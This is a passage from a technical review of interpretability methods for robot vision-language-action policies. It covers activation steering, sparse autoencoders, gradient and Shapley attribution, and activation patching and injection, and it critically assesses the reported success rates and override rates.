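For example, with w = (3, 4), b = 0 and h = (1, 1), the observer reads 7. To reach 12, the controller adds (5/25) × (3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8). If the reading is already 12, it adds nothing. Swann and colleagues' steering method adds the same amount at every step. A correction that depends on the current state seems better suited to a task that changes from moment to moment. Grant and colleagues report that the method changed how π0.5 grasped and which object it chose on a physical robot.

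The drawback of an observer is that it needs labelled examples of a property chosen in advance. SAEs need no labels, and Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest using them to discover properties. The method in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) needs only a record of which rollouts succeeded. It pushes one layer's activations towards the region that successful rollouts occupy. Grant and colleagues report that this raised the success rates of π0.5, π0-FAST and GR00T, which is more useful to an engineer than making the robot hover.

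### Do SAEs do better?

None of these studies shows that SAEs steer robots better than simpler methods. The closest comparison comes from Grant and colleagues, who replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler words and tried to restore the goal by editing PaliGemma's activations. One edit added the average difference between activations with the real instruction and with the filler. At layer 5, this simple direction restored the chosen task in 74 of 150 attempts, while a direction built from 32 SAE features restored it in 64. The gap is small enough to be chance. The SAE captured much of the useful signal but gave no visible advantage over the simpler method.

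For X-VLA and GR00T, they passed the difference between the two instructions through a per-token SAE before adding it.

| Policy and layer | Attempts | Successes, original difference | Successes, through the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, layer 0 | 90 | 50 | 54 |
| X-VLA, layer 2 | 90 | 48 | 46 |
| GR00T, layer 2 | 100 | 94 | 66 |
| GR00T, layer 6 | 100 | 93 | 88 |

The SAE never did clearly better, and at layer 2 of GR00T it did much worse. Jin and colleagues also compared their edits with equally large edits along directions from outside the SAE. They call SAEs a sparse but imperfect basis for intervention, and they don't claim an advantage over simpler methods in their conclusions.

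Simple classifiers are also a strong baseline for predicting failure. Grant and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the original activations to predict whether a rollout would succeed. In GR00T, they were right 96.4% of the time. In OpenVLA-OFT, they ranked a successful rollout above a failed one 97% of the time. Some of this performance may come from detecting which tasks are hard, so a fair test would compare successes and failures within the same task. A failure detector based on sparse features would have to match these classifiers or give explanations that help an engineer fix the fault.

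## Which inputs and activations determine a robot's actions

Attribution for a robot policy can explain a single command or the outcome of the whole task, and the two explanations can differ greatly. Suppose a gripper is descending towards a mug, and the wrist camera shows that the handle points sideways. Each command lowers the gripper by 5 mm and turns it by one degree. The turn is a small part of each command, so the wrist image seems to matter little. But after 30 commands, the gripper has turned 30 degrees and its fingers fit around the handle. Without the wrist image, they would hit the handle and the attempt would fail.

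An input can change one of a robot's commands without changing the outcome of the task. Glare in one camera image may shift a command by several centimetres, but the next image shows the error and the policy corrects it. To find out which inputs determine the outcome, a researcher has to change an input and let the robot continue to the end of the task.

### Gradients of a single action

A policy outputs many numbers instead of one score per class, so a gradient method first has to combine them into one. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, average all the commands the policy has planned into one vector u and use the score

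s = u · d, where d = u/‖u‖ stays constant while they compute the gradient

They then calculate what share of the gradient, summed over all pixels, falls on the object the task is about. A share of 0.3 means 30% of the local influence on s comes from that object's pixels.

This score measures only changes along the direction the arm is already moving. Suppose the average command is 3 cm forward, or (3, 0). If a small change to the mug's pixels turned the command into (3, 0.5), s would still be 3, because the sideways part is perpendicular to d. A change to (3.5, 0) would raise s to 3.5. The saliency map can therefore miss pixels that steer the arm towards the mug and highlight pixels that affect only its speed. Computing separate gradients for each direction of movement and for the gripper would avoid this problem.

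Zhao and colleagues used the gradients to examine STAR, their method for improving VLAs without retraining. In π0.5, hiding the task's object changed the middle layers of the action expert more than the late ones, so STAR carries a running average of each layer's update through the last third of the layers. Hiding the object changed the last layer's activation by 8.7% of its length with STAR and 5.6% without it. Hiding the same number of pixels elsewhere had about half the effect. Attention maps barely changed, so the difference would have been hard to see in them.

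The share of the gradient on the object rose in all five parts of LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO that alters the instructions, objects and scenes. However, π0.5's success rate rose in only two of them and fell slightly in the other three. The largest gain was on altered tasks, from 6.8% to 18.8%. On a physical robot, success rose from 17 to 19 of 40 attempts, which could easily be chance. A larger share of the gradient on the right object is therefore weak evidence that the robot will succeed more often.

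### Rerunning the task with inputs missing

To attribute success instead of single commands, Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, rerun whole tasks. They studied OpenVLA-OFT, whose inputs are a camera facing the scene, a camera on the wrist, the robot's readings of its own position (proprioception) and the instruction. Their method has five steps:

1. Record one successful rollout and divide it into phases where the commands change abruptly.
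2. Move each boundary to the nearest moment at which the policy receives new inputs, which happens every eight commands.
3. Treat each input in each phase as a separate block. Five phases and four inputs give 20 blocks.
4. Rerun the task from the same starting position with some of the blocks replaced by an average image, an average position reading or an empty instruction.
5. Estimate each block's Shapley value for success by adding the blocks in 128 random orders.

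For the first step, Kim and Park compare the commands before and after each possible boundary. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of commands on each side, and m₁ and m₂ are their averages in standard deviations, the size of the change is

C = √(n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)) · |m₁ − m₂|

A boundary between phases requires C to exceed 5. For example, if the gripper command averages 0 over 16 steps and 2 over the next 16, C is √8 × 2, or about 5.7, so a new phase begins when the command changes.

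The fourth step makes this a test of the outcome, because the inputs that Kim and Park leave intact come from the new run rather than the recording. If the gripper drifts because the wrist image is missing in phase 1, the camera shows that drift in phase 2, and the policy can correct it or fail.

With 20 blocks, there are over a million combinations of missing inputs. Adding blocks in 128 orders takes 2,688 runs per task, since each order needs 21 runs, from no blocks to all 20. In artificial games with known Shapley values, using 128 orders gave an average error below 0.03.

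The most important input changed between neighbouring phases in 25 of the 30 LIBERO tasks. In LIBERO-Object, the wrist camera mattered early, and the camera facing the scene became more important towards the end. In LIBERO-Goal, the instruction mattered most in the early phases, and the wrist camera and proprioception became more important later. The early importance of the instruction makes sense because the ten tasks in that suite share a scene, so the robot needs the instruction to identify its goal before it can start.

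The figure of 25 tasks probably overstates how often one input replaces another as the most important. Kim and Park count inputs tied for the highest value as jointly most important, so a change can mean that one input joined or left a tie. Only 37 of the 92 changes replaced all the leading inputs. Small sampling errors can also reorder inputs with similar values. It would help to know how many changes would appear if the same analysis were repeated.

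To check the rankings, Kim and Park replaced the top one to five blocks and measured how much the robot's success dropped. They also kept only those blocks and measured how much success returned. Higher scores are better in both columns.

| How blocks are ranked | Replacing the top blocks | Keeping only the top blocks |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Shapley values within each phase | 0.796 | 0.082 |
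| Loss of success when one block is missing | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Change in the next action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

IMPACT-VLA beat the ranking based on changes in the next action on both measures, and the confidence intervals for both differences exclude zero. This is good evidence that single-step perturbation misses inputs that matter for the task. Most of the gain in the first column seems to come from measuring task success rather than changes in the next action, because replacing one block at a time did nearly as well with far fewer runs. The low scores in the second column show that five blocks are rarely enough to complete a task.

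Inputs can also replace each other across phases. Among pairs of blocks with a negative interaction, the later block added 0.025 to the success rate when the earlier one was present and 0.082 when it was missing. Selecting such pairs guarantees much of this difference, because a negative interaction means that one block helps more when the other is absent. In a new sample of runs, the strongest of these interactions remained negative on average but were weaker and less consistent than the positive ones.

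In 62.5% of cases where the two inputs in a pair seemed interchangeable, the later input restored task success without returning the arm to its original path. Comparing the arm's movements with a successful recording would count these attempts as errors, even though the robot completed the task.

The results come from one policy in simulation, and the phases come from one successful rollout per task. The replacement images may also disrupt the policy more than an uninformative input would. Rankings were fairly similar when Kim and Park used grey, blurred or noisy images instead, with average correlations of 0.73 to 0.82.

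### When gradient estimates fail inside the policy

The same difference between an estimate and a test appears inside the network. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compared activation patching with its gradient estimate, attribution patching, in the action-generating parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a newer version of GR00T N1.5.

One experiment took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and changed the instruction in five ways: replacing a word with a synonym, using a more general word, reversing a direction such as "left", naming an object that wasn't in the scene, or deleting the instruction. It then copied activations from the run with the correct instruction into the run with the altered one, and measured how this changed the error in the predicted movement.

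| | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between estimated and actual effects | 0.946 | 0.089 |
| Correlation between their rankings | 0.972 | 0.097 |

In GR00T N1.7, the estimate is therefore a good substitute for the full test. In π0.5, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The estimate was furthest off where it got the sign wrong. At four layers, activation patching showed that activations from the correct instruction reduced the error by 0.05 to 0.35, as one would expect, but attribution patching predicted an increase of 0.0002 to 0.0013.

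Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that π0.5 responds too abruptly for a gradient to predict the effect of a change, and that the errors are worst in early layers because more of the network follows them. Their evidence for the pattern across layers is mixed. They report that for changes other than reversed directions, the gradient estimate worked reasonably well in early layers and underestimated effects in later ones.

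The two policies differ in training and size as well as in how language reaches the action generator, so the comparison doesn't show why the estimate fails in only one of them. π0.5's action expert has 18 layers, so testing each layer exactly takes only 18 extra runs per example. Attribution patching saves much more time on thousands of SAE features, but an engineer would have to check the highest-ranked features with real interventions.

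Both policies reacted strongly to reversed directions and deleted instructions, but little to synonyms or the names of absent objects. Even the exact method compares only the next movement with a recorded demonstration. It shows that the instruction influences the action, but not that the robot would follow an altered instruction.

### Injecting another task's activations

Grant and colleagues applied patching to whole rollouts. They recorded a policy's activations while the robot completed one task, then wrote them into the same layers while it attempted another. They measured the result by comparing the robot's movement with the normal movements for both tasks.

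For example, suppose the recorded task requires moving right, (1, 0), the current task requires moving forwards, (0, 1), and the robot moves (1, 0.2). The cosine similarity is 0.98 with the recorded task and 0.20 with the current one, so the recorded task has overridden the current one. Grant and colleagues count nearly equal similarities as a tie and leave ties out of their main override rate.

Excluding ties can make a rate look higher. If 40 attempts resemble the recorded task, 10 resemble the current one and 50 are ties, the rate is 80%, although only 40% of all attempts clearly show an override. The main rates are 99.6% for π0.5, 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. The table gives the rates with ties included, counting a tie as an override if the recorded task is even slightly closer.

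| Policy | Episodes | Closer to the recorded task | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 77.9% | 20.9% |
| X-VLA | 2,907 | 52.8% | 32.7% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 180 | 6.7% | 5.6% |

Only the π0.5 result is overwhelming. A movement unrelated to either task would be closer to the recorded one about half the time, so SmolVLA's 52.1% isn't evidence of an override. GR00T's rate depends heavily on the measure. Its main figure is 57.0%, but its rate is 6.7% by another measure. Leaving out ties could raise the lower figure to at most 7.1%, so they can't explain the difference. The likely reason for it is that the table uses the gripper's velocity for GR00T and X-VLA, but the policy's commands for π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT. X-VLA's rate is 39.5% when measured by its commands.

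Grant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned policies learn movements tied to positions in the workspace, rather than general skills such as "pick up the bowl wherever it is". They tested this with π0.5 on a UR10e, a physical robot arm. After they moved the object, the arm went to the recorded position in all 50 trials, so it was following coordinates rather than the object, at least for the one pair of tasks they tested.

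### What the controls rule out

As a control, Grant and colleagues replaced the recorded activations in π0.5 with random vectors of the same length, to check whether replacing activations just disturbs the policy until it falls back on a movement it knows. In 50 episodes, 22% of the movements resembled the recorded task, 42% resembled the current one and 36% were ties. The robot never completed the current task. With ties included, the override rate was 50%, and in a repeat with 200 episodes it was 45.5%. On the physical arm, random vectors caused incoherent movement.

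The injected activations were also unusual for the policy. At layer 16 of the action expert, only 0.4% of them lay within the range that covers 95% of natural activations from other tasks. Random vectors were at least as unusual but didn't produce the recorded movement. These controls are convincing evidence that the content of the recorded activations matters, not only the size of the disturbance.

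The results don't rule out the simpler explanation that the robot is replaying a recording. In π0.5, Grant and colleagues replaced the full output of layers 16 and 17, the last two in the expert. The final step, which produces the commands, reads layer 17, so almost nothing from the current scene can reach it. Even if the policy normally tracked objects perfectly, the robot would then roughly repeat the recorded commands and arrive at the recorded position wherever the object stood.

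Two other results are consistent with replay. The override rate didn't change when Grant and colleagues varied the number of training demonstrations tenfold, as expected if the recording determines the movement. The rate was much lower in SmolVLA, but the injection there replaced only the MLP outputs, as the SAEs did, so information about the current scene could still pass through. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that SmolVLA relies less on fixed positions.

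A narrower injection had much less effect. Grant and colleagues replaced only the 20 of 1,024 dimensions at layer 17 that best distinguished the goals. The robot still completed its current task in every attempt on three of five task pairs, and in 67% of attempts on a fourth. A goal can thus be read from these dimensions, but changing them didn't reliably change the robot's behaviour. Replacing 20 random dimensions would show whether an edit this small could be expected to have any effect.

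### Does vision override language?

In the first version of their paper, Grant and colleagues claimed that the visual pathway dominates in every architecture, partly because π0.5 seemed to work almost as well without an instruction. The latest version gives very different figures. The table shows success rates in percent. The results for the other three policies are from the first version.

| Policy | Object, correct instruction | Object, no instruction | Goal, correct instruction | Goal, no instruction |
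|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, first version | 77.4 | 77.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| π0.5, latest version | 92.0 | 31.6 | 90.0 | 5.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| X-VLA | 100 | 60 | 94 | 10 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93 | 70 | 97 | 0 |

The original 80.0% was hard to believe. The LIBERO-Goal tasks share a scene, so without an instruction, a policy's inputs don't show which goal is correct. Choosing a goal at random would succeed about 10% of the time. Another table in the first version listed 0% for π0.5 without an instruction. The latest figure, 5.8%, fits the suite's design much better.

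The latest version limits the claim to scenes that make the goal clear by themselves, and to four of the five policies. The other policies' results support this narrower claim. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded every time even when the instruction named the wrong object, so vision overrode language in that suite. On LIBERO-Goal, naming the wrong object reduced its success rate to 10%.

The injection experiments are weaker evidence about language than they seem. When π0.5 had no instruction, Grant and colleagues recovered 88% of the lost success on LIBERO-Goal by injecting PaliGemma activations from runs with the correct instruction. They first interpreted such recoveries as evidence that vision dominates, but PaliGemma processes the image and the text together, so the injection could have restored the missing instruction.

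The same problem affects another experiment in the first version, in which the robot received one instruction along with activations recorded under a different one. It followed the recorded activations in 93.3% of attempts. Since those activations already contained the effects of the other instruction, the experiment compared the influence of two instructions, one of which was inserted deeper in the network.

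Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with filler words and edited only those tokens. Adding a single direction to them at layer 2 of PaliGemma let the robot complete the intended task in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with 12 with no edit, 6 with a random direction and 2 with the edit for another task. With the real instruction, it succeeded in 139. Language information can therefore determine π0.5's goal when the scene allows more than one. The experiment doesn't show which goal the robot would pursue if the edit conflicted with a real instruction.

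### From injection to normal operation

Replacing whole layers shows what a policy's activations can make the robot do, but not how the policy chooses its actions without intervention. Changing the scene or the instruction while leaving the network unchanged is a better way to study that. Zhao and colleagues report results from such tests on LIBERO-PRO, again as success rates in percent.

| Change from the original tasks | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 |
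|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | 92.8 | 81.2 |
| Different colour, texture or size of objects | 66.2 | 40.4 |
| Different background or lighting | 65.8 | 73.8 |
| Objects in different positions | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| Different target, action or goal | 6.8 | 6.0 |

Both policies almost always failed when the objects were in new positions, as expected if their movements were tied to coordinates. They also failed on new tasks, though they handled reworded instructions well. These results support Grant and colleagues' conclusion without relying on injection.

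In the failed attempts, the robot may have reached for the old position, or it may have moved towards the object and missed it. Recording where the gripper closes would show which happened. If the movements do depend on position, the policy could be using either fixed coordinates in the workspace or positions relative to the rest of the scene. Shifting the whole simulated scene together would show which it uses. Grant and colleagues suggest this test but haven't run it.
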